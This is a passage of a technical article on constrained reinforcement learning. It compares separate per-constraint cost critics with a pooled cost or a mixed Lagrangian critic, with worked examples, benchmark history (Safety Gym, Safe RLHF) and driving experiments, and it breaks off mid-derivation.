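# Separate cost critics or one combined cost in constrained reinforcement learning

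## Constraints, costs and the ways to estimate them

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. Constrained reinforcement learning adds one or more numerical costs and limits how much of each the agent may accumulate. Engineers use it when a single score poorly describes what they want. For example, a walking robot should follow its velocity commands while keeping its joints within their torque ratings, and a grid operator wants cheap power with every voltage inside its permitted band.

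Constrained reinforcement learning usually relies on predictions of future reward and future cost. When there are several costs, a designer can train one predictor for each, or combine them into a single number and train one predictor for that. Researchers have used both approaches for years, but Yang, Huang and Wang (2026) write in *Why Dedicated Critics* that the theoretical validity of the two was largely unexplored before their analysis.

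### The constrained problem

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training walking robots, defines it by sets of states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function, K cost functions, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

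Take a delivery robot in a warehouse. It earns reward for each parcel it delivers. Its collision cost c_1 is 1 on any step when it touches a shelf, a person or another robot, and 0 otherwise. Its battery-wear cost c_2 is the wear on that step, in some fixed unit, and rises when the robot accelerates hard. The reward return and the two cost returns are expected discounted totals:

J_R = E[ Σ γ^t r(t) ]

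J_k = E[ Σ γ^t c_k(t) ], for k = 1, 2

The sums run over time steps t, and E denotes the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later events less weight. With γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of a collision now. The robot must maximize J_R while keeping J_1 ≤ d_1 and J_2 ≤ d_2, where d_k is the cost limit for constraint k.

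A limit on a discounted total is hard to choose by hand. Kim and colleagues start from a per-step limit D_k, on either the probability of an unwanted event or the average of a physical variable, and convert it with d_k = D_k / (1 − γ). In the warehouse, allowing contact on 2% of steps gives d_1 = 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, and allowing an average wear of 0.1 units per step gives d_2 = 10.

These limits apply only on average, so a robot that meets d_1 = 2 may still greatly exceed that limit in some episodes. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that a policy can satisfy a CMDP's constraints by mixing rare catastrophes with long stretches of excessive caution. In one simulated driving task, a version of their agent with ordinary average constraints kept its mean cost slightly under the budget but often exceeded the budget in single episodes, sometimes by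 more than a factor of two.

### Critics and advantages

J_k is one number for the whole policy. To improve the policy, the agent also needs to know which states and actions lead to the cost. It estimates this with a critic, a learned function that predicts future cumulative reward or cost. A state-value critic V_k(s) predicts the total discounted cost from state s onward if the agent follows its current policy. An action-value critic Q_k(s, a) predicts the same total if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The corresponding critics for reward are V_R and Q_R.

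Most critics learn by temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step the algorithm compares the old prediction with a slightly better informed one, made of the cost that actually arrived plus the discounted prediction for the next state:

δ_k(t) = c_k(t) + γ V_k(s(t+1)) − V_k(s(t))

The first two terms form the training target, and δ_k is the TD error. Training moves V_k(s(t)) a little towards the target. Suppose the collision critic predicts 1.5 in the main aisle and 1.8 in a narrow side corridor. If the robot turns into the corridor without touching anything, the TD error is 0 + 0.99 × 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.28, so training raises the prediction for the main aisle even though no collision has happened.

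The advantage measures how much more an action brings than the policy's average in that state: A_k(s, a) = Q_k(s, a) − V_k(s). A positive reward advantage speaks for an action and a positive cost advantage speaks against it. Many algorithms skip the action-value critic and estimate advantages from TD errors along a recorded stretch of behaviour. The usual recipe is generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

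A_k(t) = δ_k(t) + γκ δ_k(t+1) + (γκ)² δ_k(t+2) + …

The parameter κ, between 0 and 1, sets how far into the future the estimate extends. (Papers usually call it λ, but λ has a different meaning below.) At κ = 0 the estimate is the single TD error, which has little noise but inherits the critic's errors. At κ = 1 the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, so the estimate is the observed costs minus the initial prediction. This is noisier but depends less on the critic. *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* (Huang, Yang and Wang, 2026), which is about controlling batteries in a power network, uses γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95.

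In the corridor example, suppose the robot clips a shelf on its next step and the prediction for the state after that is 1.7. The second TD error is then 1 + 0.99 × 1.7 − 1.8 = 0.88. With κ = 0.95, the decision to enter the corridor has a collision advantage of about 0.28 + 0.94 × 0.88 = 1.11, so GAE attributes part of the collision to the turn that led to it.

### The Lagrangian and its alternating updates

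The most common way to solve a CMDP attaches a price to each limit. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_R − Σ λ_k (J_k − d_k)

where π is the policy and λ_k ≥ 0 is the multiplier, or penalty weight, for constraint k. The algorithm looks for the policy that makes L large and the multipliers that make it small. If the robot exceeds its collision limit, J_1 − d_1 is positive and a larger λ_1 drags L down without bound, so a policy that breaks a limit cannot be a resting point. If the robot has slack, a larger λ_1 would raise L, and minimisation pushes λ_1 towards zero.

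In practice the two searches alternate, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out: gradient ascent on the policy, then gradient descent on the multiplier. The slope of L with respect to λ_k is −(J_k − d_k), so the descent step becomes

λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η (J_k − d_k))

with η a small step size. Suppose the robot's multipliers are λ_1 = 4 and λ_2 = 0.5, its measured costs are J_1 = 3 and J_2 = 7, and η = 0.1. The collision multiplier rises to 4.1, since the robot is 1 over its limit. The wear multiplier falls to 0.2, since the robot is 3 under.

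*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) points out that while the multipliers are fixed, between their updates, the Lagrangian defines an unconstrained decision process with a weighted reward. For the robot, that reward is r − λ_1 c_1 − λ_2 c_2. The terms λ_k d_k do not depend on the policy, so the policy update can ignore them and use the matching combination of advantages, A_R − Σ λ_k A_k. Suppose the corridor turn has a reward advantage of 3, a collision advantage of 1.11 and no effect on wear. At λ_1 = 4 the combined advantage is 3 − 4.44 = −1.44, so the update makes the turn less likely. At λ_1 = 2 it is 0.78, so the update makes the turn more likely.

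Papers disagree somewhat about how well the alternation works. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) proves that its version converges to a policy within the limit under two conditions. The critic must learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, and gradient descent on the cost must not be able to get stuck at a policy that breaks the limit. The proof does not show that the resulting policy is optimal. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) makes the stronger claim that convergence to the optimal policy is guaranteed with infinite data, because CMDPs have no duality gap, meaning that the best value of the constrained problem equals the best value of its Lagrangian version.

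The right Lagrange multipliers recover the optimal value of a constrained problem, but sometimes not the optimal policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show this with a seemingly decisive counterexample. An agent moves between a central state and two outer states, and must spend at least a third of its time in each outer state and otherwise as much as possible in the centre. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem exactly. But with a multiplier of 1 on each outer state, every state gives the same reward, so the coin-tossing policy ties with every other policy, including ones that never visit one of the outer states. Other multipliers favour policies that violate a constraint. The analysis also shows that an agent meets its constraints over the long run if it keeps updating the multipliers while it acts and keeps switching to the policy that is best for the current ones. The difficulty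 in recovering the optimal policy comes from the Lagrangian method itself, so it arises however the designer arranges the critics.

### Four designs

The alternating scheme requires a measurement of each J_k to update the multipliers and a combined advantage to update the policy. The table describes the four main ways to get these from the data, using the delivery robot and its two costs as the example.

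| Design | What the cost estimate predicts | Limits and multipliers | Recomputed when a multiplier changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled cost | Future collisions plus future wear, as one total | One limit, one multiplier | The weight on the single cost advantage |
| Mixed critic | Future λ_1 × collisions + λ_2 × wear, usually subtracted from the reward inside the same critic | Two limits, two multipliers | The critic's training target, and then the critic itself through further training |
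| Independent critics | Future collisions in one network, future wear in another | Two limits, two multipliers | The weights in the sum of advantages |
| Multi-head critic | Future collisions and future wear, as two outputs of one network | Two limits, two multipliers | The weights in the sum of advantages |

The last column covers only the multipliers. Whenever the policy changes, the correct predictions change, so every critic in the table must be updated.

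*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses a single "all-encompassing" cost, which combines the costs if there are several sources. It uses separate critics for the reward and this cost because the Lagrange multiplier λ "may change rapidly".

The mixed critic is modelled on that of Tessler and colleagues, which learns the value of r − λc directly for one constraint. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) extends this to N constraints, with one critic trained on the reward minus all the weighted costs. This critic cannot provide J_1 and J_2 separately because it estimates only the combined value. The algorithm therefore keeps a running average of each cost and uses it to update that cost's multiplier. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020) needs a similar arrangement for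 off-policy learning, in which the agent learns from a buffer of past experience. It records the raw cost of every step in that buffer, puts λ into the critic's TD target, and fills a second buffer with costs for the multiplier update.

Huang and colleagues use a separate critic network for the reward and for each of three costs: the size of voltage violations, the number of violations and the overload on power lines. Kim and colleagues had more than ten constraints and did not want a network for each, so they trained a single cost network with one output per constraint. Their policy update uses a barrier function, a term that grows steeply as a cost nears its limit, instead of Lagrange multipliers, but a cost network like theirs works with either method.

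### Changing the problem or changing the estimate

Unlike the other three designs, pooling changes the problem the algorithm solves. It replaces the robot's two limits with one, say J_1 + J_2 ≤ 12, so a robot with eight discounted collisions and four units of wear passes. More data or a more accurate critic can't fix this. A mixed critic keeps both limits, each with its own multiplier, and changes only how the algorithm estimates the combined value that the policy update needs.

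A designer can also do both, by pooling the costs and then training one critic on r − λ(c_1 + c_2). The designer therefore chooses how many limits to keep and, separately, whether to put the multipliers inside the critic's target. A clean experiment changes one of these choices and holds the other fixed.

Published comparisons often leave unclear whether a single cost critic estimates a plain sum of the costs or a sum weighted by the multipliers. Huang and colleagues test their design against a single-critic version with the same state encoder, policy network and multiplier update, but say only that this version combines the three costs in one cost critic. If it uses a plain sum, it has only one cost advantage, and the three multipliers can't weight the costs separately. If it uses a multiplier-weighted sum, it is a mixed critic, and the comparison tests only the effect of estimating the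 costs separately. The choice matters because the costs differ greatly in size. For example, when the upper voltage bound is 1.05 times nominal, a single bus (a connection point in the network) at 1.06 adds 0.01 to the cost for the size of violations and 1 to the cost for their number, so the count would dominate a plain sum. The paper's terms add to the confusion, because it contrasts its design with a "mixed-critic" Lagrangian one but elsewhere uses "Mixed" for earlier methods that put penalties into the reward.

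In an appendix, Moghimi and Ávila Pires compare one aggregate limit with separate limits that each have a multiplier and a critic. This comparison changes both the problem and the estimator, so either could explain a difference in the results.

### The linearity fact

Suppose the limits and multipliers are the same on both sides, so that only the critic differs. Then there is an exact relation between the designs. Write V_mix for the value of the weighted reward r − Σ λ_k c_k. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and constant factors move outside, so

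V_mix(s) = E[ Σ γ^t ( r(t) − Σ λ_k c_k(t) ) ] = V_R(s) − Σ λ_k V_k(s)

Tessler and colleagues state this relation for one cost, and it extends directly to several. It also holds for action values and therefore for advantages. If the predictions satisfy the relation, their TD errors do too, and the GAE estimates also satisfy it as long as every signal uses the same κ.

Suppose the robot is in a state where V_R = 20, V_1 = 1.5 and V_2 = 6, with λ_1 = 4 and λ_2 = 0.5. The separate critics combine to 20 − 4 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 6 = 11. A perfect mixed critic also outputs 11, so the policy update receives the same information from both.

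The relation holds under three conditions. First, the policy must be the same throughout, because each value is defined for a particular policy. Second, all the signals must share one discount factor. If the designer discounts collisions at 0.9 and reward at 0.99, the weighted sum of the values still exists, but no single critic with one discount factor can learn it by the TD rule. Third, the multipliers must stay fixed. If λ_1 rises from 4 to 5, the correct combined value drops from 11 to 9.5. Separate critics give the new value immediately, because only the weight on an existing prediction changes. The mixed critic keeps outputting 11 until training updates it, an effect that Yang, Huang and Wang call target drift.

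Any difference between a mixed critic and separate critics on the same problem must therefore come from learning, through finite data, the limits of the networks, moving targets or rescaling during training. But if the critics are linear functions of the same fixed features, trained on the same data with the same step sizes and plain TD updates, each update is linear in the current weights and in the signal. A mixed critic that starts as the weighted sum of the separate critics then remains their weighted sum after every step, however poor the predictions are. With constant multipliers, a gap between the designs needs something beyond this simple case, such as a neural network whose layers respond differently to a mixed signal than to separate ones, or an optimiser that rescales each network's gradients.

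## Deciding whether several constraints can share one limit

The linearity relation compares critics used to enforce the same limits. Pooling replaces those limits with a single one, so the designer has to decide whether to pool before choosing a critic. That decision depends on how the policies allowed by one limit differ from those allowed by several.

### A box and a half-space

Plot each policy as a point, with its expected cost J_1 on one axis and J_2 on the other. If the limits are 10 and 10 and costs can't be negative, the allowed policies fill a square with sides of length 10. With more constraints the square becomes a box. A pooled limit instead allows everything on one side of a slanted line, a region called a half-space:

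w_1 J_1 + w_2 J_2 ≤ d_pool

With equal weights, two limits of 10 add up to a pooled limit of 20. This accepts every policy that meets both individual limits, but it also accepts costs of (18, 2), which exceed the first limit by 80%. A pooled limit of 10 prevents such violations, because neither of two non-negative costs can exceed their sum, but it rejects (9, 9), which meets both individual limits. Pooled limits between 10 and 20 have both problems. For example, 15 accepts (15, 0) and rejects (9, 9).

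The mismatch gets worse as constraints are added. Divide each of K costs by its own limit, so that every limit becomes 1. A pooled limit of K keeps the whole box but lets one cost reach K times its limit. A pooled limit of 1 guarantees every constraint but keeps only 1/K! of the box's volume, which is a half for two constraints, a sixth for three and about one part in 3.6 million for ten. (Volume in cost space is only a rough guide, since useful policies may cluster in one corner.)

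Pooling loses nothing if every limit is 0 and the costs are non-negative, because their sum is then 0 exactly when each cost is 0. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which aims for almost-sure safety on simulated robots, sets the cost tolerance of its baselines to 0, so pooling would be harmless there. If costs can be negative, however, (12, −3) satisfies even the strict pooled limit of 10, because the negative cost on one constraint offsets the violation of the other.

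The loopholes matter because training pushes the policy towards whichever allowed point earns the most reward. Suppose the best reward obtainable at costs J_1 and J_2 is 8√J_1 + 4√J_2. Accepting more of either cost increases the reward, with diminishing returns, and at equal levels the first cost adds twice as much reward as the second.

| Limit | Costs of the best policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
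| J_1 ≤ 10 and J_2 ≤ 10 | (10, 10) | 37.9 |
| J_1 + J_2 ≤ 20 | (16, 4) | 40.0 |
| J_1 + J_2 ≤ 10 | (8, 2) | 28.3 |
| 2J_1 + J_2 ≤ 30 | (10, 10) | 37.9 |

Under the looser pooled limit, the policy earns slightly more reward because it exceeds the first limit by 60%. The stricter pooled limit is safe but reduces reward by a quarter. The single limit in the last row, however, recovers the correct answer.

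### What the right weights can recover

The weights 2 and 1 work because constrained reinforcement learning problems have no duality gap when the reward and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this. The result is surprising because the returns are not convex functions of the policy, and non-convex problems usually have a gap.

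The proof avoids this problem by describing a policy by how often it visits each state and action. Let ρ(s, a) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. Each return is then a weighted sum, J_k = Σ c_k(s, a) ρ(s, a) / (1 − γ), with an integral replacing the sum if states are continuous. The set of achievable ρ is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two policies' ρ is also the ρ of some policy.

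Now write P(d) for the best reward obtainable at limits d = (d_1, …, d_K). Take the best policy for one set of limits and the best policy for another. The policy with their averaged visit shares has the average of their costs and the average of their rewards. So P at the average limits is at least the average of the two values of P, which makes P concave. A concave function lies below its tangent, and Slater's condition ensures that a tangent with finite slopes exists. Call the slopes λ*_k. Every policy π then satisfies

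J_R(π) ≤ P(d) + Σ λ*_k (J_k(π) − d_k)

Moving the sum to the left shows that no policy can push the Lagrangian at λ* above P(d), so there is no gap.

The same inequality shows that pooling the constraints leaves the optimal value unchanged if the weights are the optimal multipliers λ*_k and the pooled limit is Σ λ*_k d_k. For any policy that meets this limit, the sum on the right of the inequality is zero or negative, so the policy's reward can't exceed P(d). Every policy that meets the separate limits also meets the pooled one, so the two problems have the same optimal value. In the example, the slopes of the reward at (10, 10) are 1.26 and 0.63, so the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1.

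The designer doesn't know these weights in advance because they depend on the environment, the reward and the limits together. If the reward for the second activity doubles, so that the best achievable reward becomes 8√J_1 + 8√J_2, and the old pooled limit stays in place, the best policy moves to costs of (5, 20). The second cost is then twice its limit. The usual way to find the new weights is to measure J_1 and J_2 separately and adjust a multiplier for each, but a designer who does that is already running the algorithm with separate limits. Paternain and colleagues point out that fixed weights and explicit limits give the same set of trade-offs, but that the relation between them is not trivial and the limits are often much simpler to specify.

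Even the correct weights may not ensure that each constraint is met, because several policies can tie for the best pooled value. In the coin-tossing example from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the pooled version with the optimal multipliers requires only that the agent spend two thirds of its time in the two outer states combined. An agent that repeats the cycle "centre, first outer state, first outer state" meets that requirement while spending as much time in the centre as possible, but it never visits the second outer state.

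Ties like this are probably common. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observe that an unconstrained decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, while constrained problems often require a randomised one. If both kinds of policy maximise the Lagrangian at λ*, the maximiser is not unique. A simpler version of the problem arises when a constraint has slack at the optimum. Its multiplier is 0, so the pooled limit leaves it out, and a tied policy may violate it.

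The theorem is also limited because it covers all possible policies, whereas practical algorithms search over the parameters of a network. Paternain and colleagues argue that this makes almost no difference if the network is flexible enough. A network that matches any policy's action probabilities to within ε shifts the visit shares by at most ε / (1 − γ), or 100ε at γ = 0.99. But in *Every Sample Counts*, which fine-tunes language models under constraints, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) write that the non-convexity of neural networks prevents strong duality, which weakens guarantees of both feasibility and optimality. Ribeiro is an author of both papers, and the two positions are compatible because a flexible network can make the duality gap small without closing it.

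A duality gap appears when the environment's model is uncertain and the policy must do well in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in an interval, and the gap is non-zero unless the ends of the interval coincide. In such a problem, the best reward under a pooled limit weighted by the optimal multipliers may be higher than any policy can earn while meeting each limit separately.

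### When the harms share a budget

Pooling costs is right when the designer has a single budget. Suppose the warehouse pays for damaged shelves and damaged parcels from one repair fund of 20 units. Spending 18 on shelves and 2 on parcels is then no worse than spending 10 on each. Separate limits of 10 would be a mistake because they would reject spending 12 on shelves and 3 on parcels, which totals only 15. The same applies to energy that the wheels and the arm draw from one battery.

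A cap on the probability of any accident is also a single budget. Let J_1 be the probability that an episode includes a collision and J_2 the probability that it includes a dropped parcel. By the union bound, the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, so J_1 + J_2 ≤ 0.05 guarantees that at most 5% of episodes include an accident. The sum overestimates this probability when both accidents can happen in the same episode. If 4% of episodes include both and the rest include neither, the sum is 8% but the true probability is 4%. A designer can avoid this overestimate by assigning a cost of 1 to the first accident in an episode and 0 to any later ones. The undiscounted expected cost then equals the probability of an accident, and estimating it requires only one critic.

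Combining constraints under one limit is a mistake when nobody would defend the trade-offs set by the weights. *OmniPiano* (2026), a set of piano-playing tasks for robot hands, adds up weighted costs for excessive joint motion, contact between the hands, actuator power and risk to particular joints, then applies one limit to the total. The weights therefore set how much electrical power counts as equal to one collision between the hands. This may be acceptable in a benchmark, where the aim is to compare algorithms on a fixed problem, but on a real robot it could let a policy offset collisions that damage a finger by saving power.

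The same problem arises when costs share a unit but differ in severity. If an injury counts as 100 scratches, the pooled limit lets the agent cause one more injury for every 100 scratches it avoids. Legal limits usually can't be traded against each other, since a regulator who caps both noise and emissions won't allow excess emissions because the engine is quiet.

Some requirements differ in form. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of drones that carry network traffic. Avoiding collisions is a physical requirement on every state, a latency bound may be statistical and apply over a time window, a battery reserve may apply to the whole mission, and limits on radio interference may come from regulation. The book argues that a single reward can't cleanly express all of these. A single summed cost has the same problem.

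A limit of J_1 + J_2 ≤ 20 allows both (20, 0) and (0, 20). A quick check is whether the designer would accept a policy at both of these extremes; if not, the costs need separate limits. The answer can differ from pair to pair, so it often makes sense to pool costs within groups. The warehouse could put damage to shelves and parcels under one limit in money, and contact with people under another. It should still log each cost separately, since the total won't show which harm is growing.

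### How pooling became the default in benchmarks

Many researchers learned constrained reinforcement learning using a pooled cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box in a cluttered space. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes five kinds of unsafe element: hazardous areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. At every step the software reports a separate cost for each kind the user has chosen to constrain. It also reports an aggregate, either the sum of the costs or an indicator that equals 1 if any of them is non-zero.

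The paper defines the constrained problem with a separate threshold for each cost, but its experiments "fold all safety requirements into a single constraint". They use the indicator cost and allow an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Six of the 18 constrained tasks penalise only hazardous areas, so they have just one cost. The other 12 combine at least two kinds of harm. In the button tasks, 25 steps spent hitting gremlins count the same as 25 steps spent in hazardous areas.

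If each separate cost is 0 or 1, the indicator's total is at least as large as any single cost's total and at most as large as the sum of all the costs' totals. A limit of 25 on the indicator therefore guarantees that no kind of harm occurs on more than 25 steps per episode on average. But it can't enforce a stricter limit for one kind, and it doesn't count a second violation on the same step. If a robot is already standing in a hazardous area, breaking a vase adds nothing to the total. The limit also doesn't keep accidents rare, because an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode still allows an accident in every episode.

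Ray and colleagues' choice is defensible because they wanted to separate safety from task performance, and one limit is enough for that. They object to a fixed penalty in the reward because nobody can translate a desired level of safety into the correct penalty before running the algorithm. But a summed cost also fixes the weights between harms, and the same objection applies to those weights.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym, kept its three robots and added tasks with speed limits. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs up to 200 times faster than comparable suites, but each of its tasks still has one cost and one threshold, again 25. Its circling task combines a cost for hazards with a cost for leaving the arena, starting at the second level because the easiest level has no hazards. Its walking task combines a cost for falling over with a cost for stepping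 into hazard zones, which grows with the depth of the step. These costs are graded, so a limit of 25 no longer means 25 unsafe steps, and the coefficients determine how many bad steps equal one fall.

Separate limits are becoming more common in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting. *CORMA* (2026) gives every constraint its own budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the remaining budget for each constraint to the state and treats an action as safe only if it is safe for all of them, so the safe region is again the box. The method also learns an independent critic for each cost. Its motivating example, avoiding collisions while maintaining battery levels, is close to the warehouse robot.

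### One cost for fourteen kinds of harm

Language models went through a similar history. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that score well under a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people prefer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) split this signal in two. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings.

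The crowdworkers also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, considering 14 categories of harm. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category, the same any-violation rule as Safety Gym's indicator. The cost model learns from both the labels and the rankings. Its output is positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one, and the size reflects how the crowdworkers ranked pairs. The rankings therefore implicitly determine the relative weight of different kinds of harm, which nobody sets explicitly. Training then uses one threshold and one multiplier.

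Because the cost can be negative, harmless responses can cancel out harmful ones in the average. Nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which satisfies a limit of 0. Dai and colleagues first required every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most 0, but reinforcement learning could not easily enforce this, so they limited the average instead. They added an adjustable offset to make that limit stricter.

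Over three rounds of the method, the share of responses that people flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation prompts. None of the seven fixed weights tested between reward and cost, from 0.01 to 100, balanced the two as well as the adaptive multiplier. These results are good evidence for adapting the weight between helpfulness and harm, but they are little evidence about whether to merge the harms, because all of those runs used a single cost. The overall rate of 2.45% could also hide an increase in a rare category of harm.

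One of the paper's findings arguably supports splitting harm further. When crowdworkers gave a single overall preference, they agreed with one another 61.65% of the time. With separate questions, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. If combining two qualities in one question confuses people, combining 14 harms may do so too. Dai and colleagues planned to add more preference categories in later work.

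Much of the follow-up work kept the single cost and changed how to enforce its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on the same cost model and requires the limit to hold with high confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

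Hounie and colleagues go further in separating limits, but by input rather than by type of harm. They give each training example its own constraint and multiplier because, they argue, a model can satisfy a constraint on average while violating it badly on inputs that are rare or hard to learn. Their safety task requires the probability of a refusal to be high enough on each harmful prompt and low enough on each harmless one. If these two requirements shared one limit, a model that refused everything could offset its failures on harmless prompts with its success on harmful ones. In tests on small language models, the method reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance. It is a supervised method with no critics, so it is relevant only to the choice of limits.

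### Evidence from driving

*Multi-Constraint Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct argument for keeping constraints distinct in reinforcement learning, which is that some constraints tend to overshadow others when a designer adds them to the reward with fixed weights. This is hard to prevent in driving, because a car sometimes can't avoid a collision, keep its distance from fixed objects and make progress all at once.

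Objective Suppression trains a critic Q_k for each risk and uses the predictions to rescale the policy update in each situation. It multiplies the reward term by exp(−κ Σ Q_k), where κ sets how strongly predicted risk shrinks that term. At κ = 1, two predicted risks of 0.1 leave 82% of the reward term, and two risks of 1 leave 14%. Each risk's own term grows with its predicted value, so a likely collision affects the update more than an unlikely lane departure. The experiments combine this method with Recovery RL, an earlier method that switches control to a second policy when the first proposes a dangerous action.

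The driving test used 200,000 training steps and three random seeds. The first baseline subtracts weighted penalties from the reward, and the second is Recovery RL alone.

| Method | Task reward | Collisions | Out-of-lane score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | 159.42 | 0.55 | 63.03 |
| Recovery RL | 124.80 | 0.24 | 33.35 |
| Objective Suppression with Recovery RL | 83.17 | 0.078 | 13.04 |

Compared with Recovery RL, collisions fell by about two thirds and lane departures by about 60%. Reward also fell by a third, though Zhou and colleagues call the loss small. The reward measures progress along the route, and a car that covers less ground has fewer chances to hit something. Collisions per unit of reward still fell by about half, and lane departures by about 40%, which suggests that the improvement is real, although dividing by reward is a crude correction. The exact sizes of these changes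 are uncertain because there were three seeds and the results varied widely (Recovery RL's reward varied by ±50).

Adding costs together can hide an increase in one of them. In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot had to avoid moving obstacles and avoid collapsing. With κ = 1, Objective Suppression had 2.93 collisions, compared with 6.47 for Recovery RL, but its collapse score was higher, at 0.54 compared with 0.42. The difference in collapse scores is within the noise over five seeds, but a plain sum of the two costs would have shown only a large improvement, because collisions are much more numerous.

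The same test also shows one constraint overshadowing another. Recovery RL trains its second policy to minimise a weighted sum of the two risks, and the results depended heavily on the weight on collapsing. The robot ignored obstacles when this weight was high, so collisions rose sharply, but it tended to collapse in front of them when the weight was low.

However, neither baseline uses a pooled limit with a learned multiplier, and Objective Suppression also has hand-set weights. The results support treating each risk separately, but they don't measure how much of the gain comes from separate limits rather than from separate critics or the suppression rule.

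## Training the estimates while the penalty weights change

When each cost has its own limit, the algorithm adjusts several multipliers throughout training. Each adjustment changes the target of a mixed critic but not the targets of separate critics. The size of this change follows from the linearity relation.

### How far the target moves

For simplicity, leave out the reward and consider a mixed critic trained on the weighted costs alone. Its correct output in state s is Σ λ_k V_k(s). Now let the multipliers change by Δλ_k while the policy stays fixed. Each V_k depends only on the policy, so it stays the same, and the correct output changes by

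Σ (λ_k + Δλ_k) V_k(s) − Σ λ_k V_k(s) = Σ Δλ_k V_k(s)

If the critic also includes the reward, its correct output V_R − Σ λ_k V_k moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose two costs have true values V_1 = 40 and V_2 = 5 in some state. The agent has exceeded its second limit, so λ_2 rises from 0.5 to 2 while λ_1 stays at 0.5. The correct weighted cost rises from 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 5 = 22.5 to 0.5 × 40 + 2 × 5 = 30. Separate critics that were accurate before the change give 30 immediately, while a mixed critic still outputs 22.5. If each update closes 10% of the remaining gap, the mixed critic's error after n updates is 7.5 × 0.9ⁿ, which is about 2.6 after ten updates and takes 41 updates to fall below 0.1.

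The drift depends on both the size of the cost and how much the multiplier changes. Since V_1 is eight times V_2, a rise of only 0.19 in λ_1 would move the target equally far.

Multipliers usually move a little at every update instead of jumping once. Suppose the target rises by v before each update and the critic then closes a fraction α of the gap. An error of e after one update becomes (1 − α)(e + v) after the next, so the error settles at

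e = v (1 − α) / α

If λ_2 rises by 0.02 per update, v is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, and a critic with α = 0.1 trails its target by 0.9. If λ_1 rises at the same rate, the critic trails by 7.2. The lag lasts as long as the multiplier keeps rising.

Closing 10% of the gap per update is optimistic for one-step TD learning, because the training target includes the critic's outdated prediction for the next state. If the critic is too low by e in every state, the TD error is only e − γe, or 0.01e at γ = 0.99. Moving each prediction 10% of the way to its target then closes only 0.1% of the gap, so halving the gap takes almost 700 updates. GAE targets close the gap faster because they contain more observed costs. With Huang and colleagues' settings, γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95, a critic that fits such a target exactly closes (1 − γ) / (1 − γκ) of a uniform gap, or about 17%, per batch.

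*Why Dedicated Critics* proves that changing multipliers bias a mixed critic, and that separate critics for the reward and each constraint avoid this bias. It also includes a simple example and experiments on power-system control. The arithmetic above illustrates the same effect but is not the paper's argument. In a summary for general readers, the researchers add that the constantly changing combined score can confuse learning and lead to more safety violations.

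How much the bias matters in a given algorithm depends on how the policy update uses the critic and on how fast the multipliers change compared with the critic, so a proof that the bias exists is not enough to determine its effect.

### When an outdated critic misleads the policy

Many algorithms use the critic only as a baseline. They record the costs and rewards that follow an action, subtract the critic's prediction for the starting state, and make the action more likely if the result is better than predicted. An error in the baseline doesn't bias this update. The policy gradient multiplies each action's score by ∇ log π(a|s), the direction that makes the action more likely. Adding any quantity b(s) that does not depend on the action contributes, on average,

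Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) b(s) = b(s) ∇ Σ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ 1 = 0

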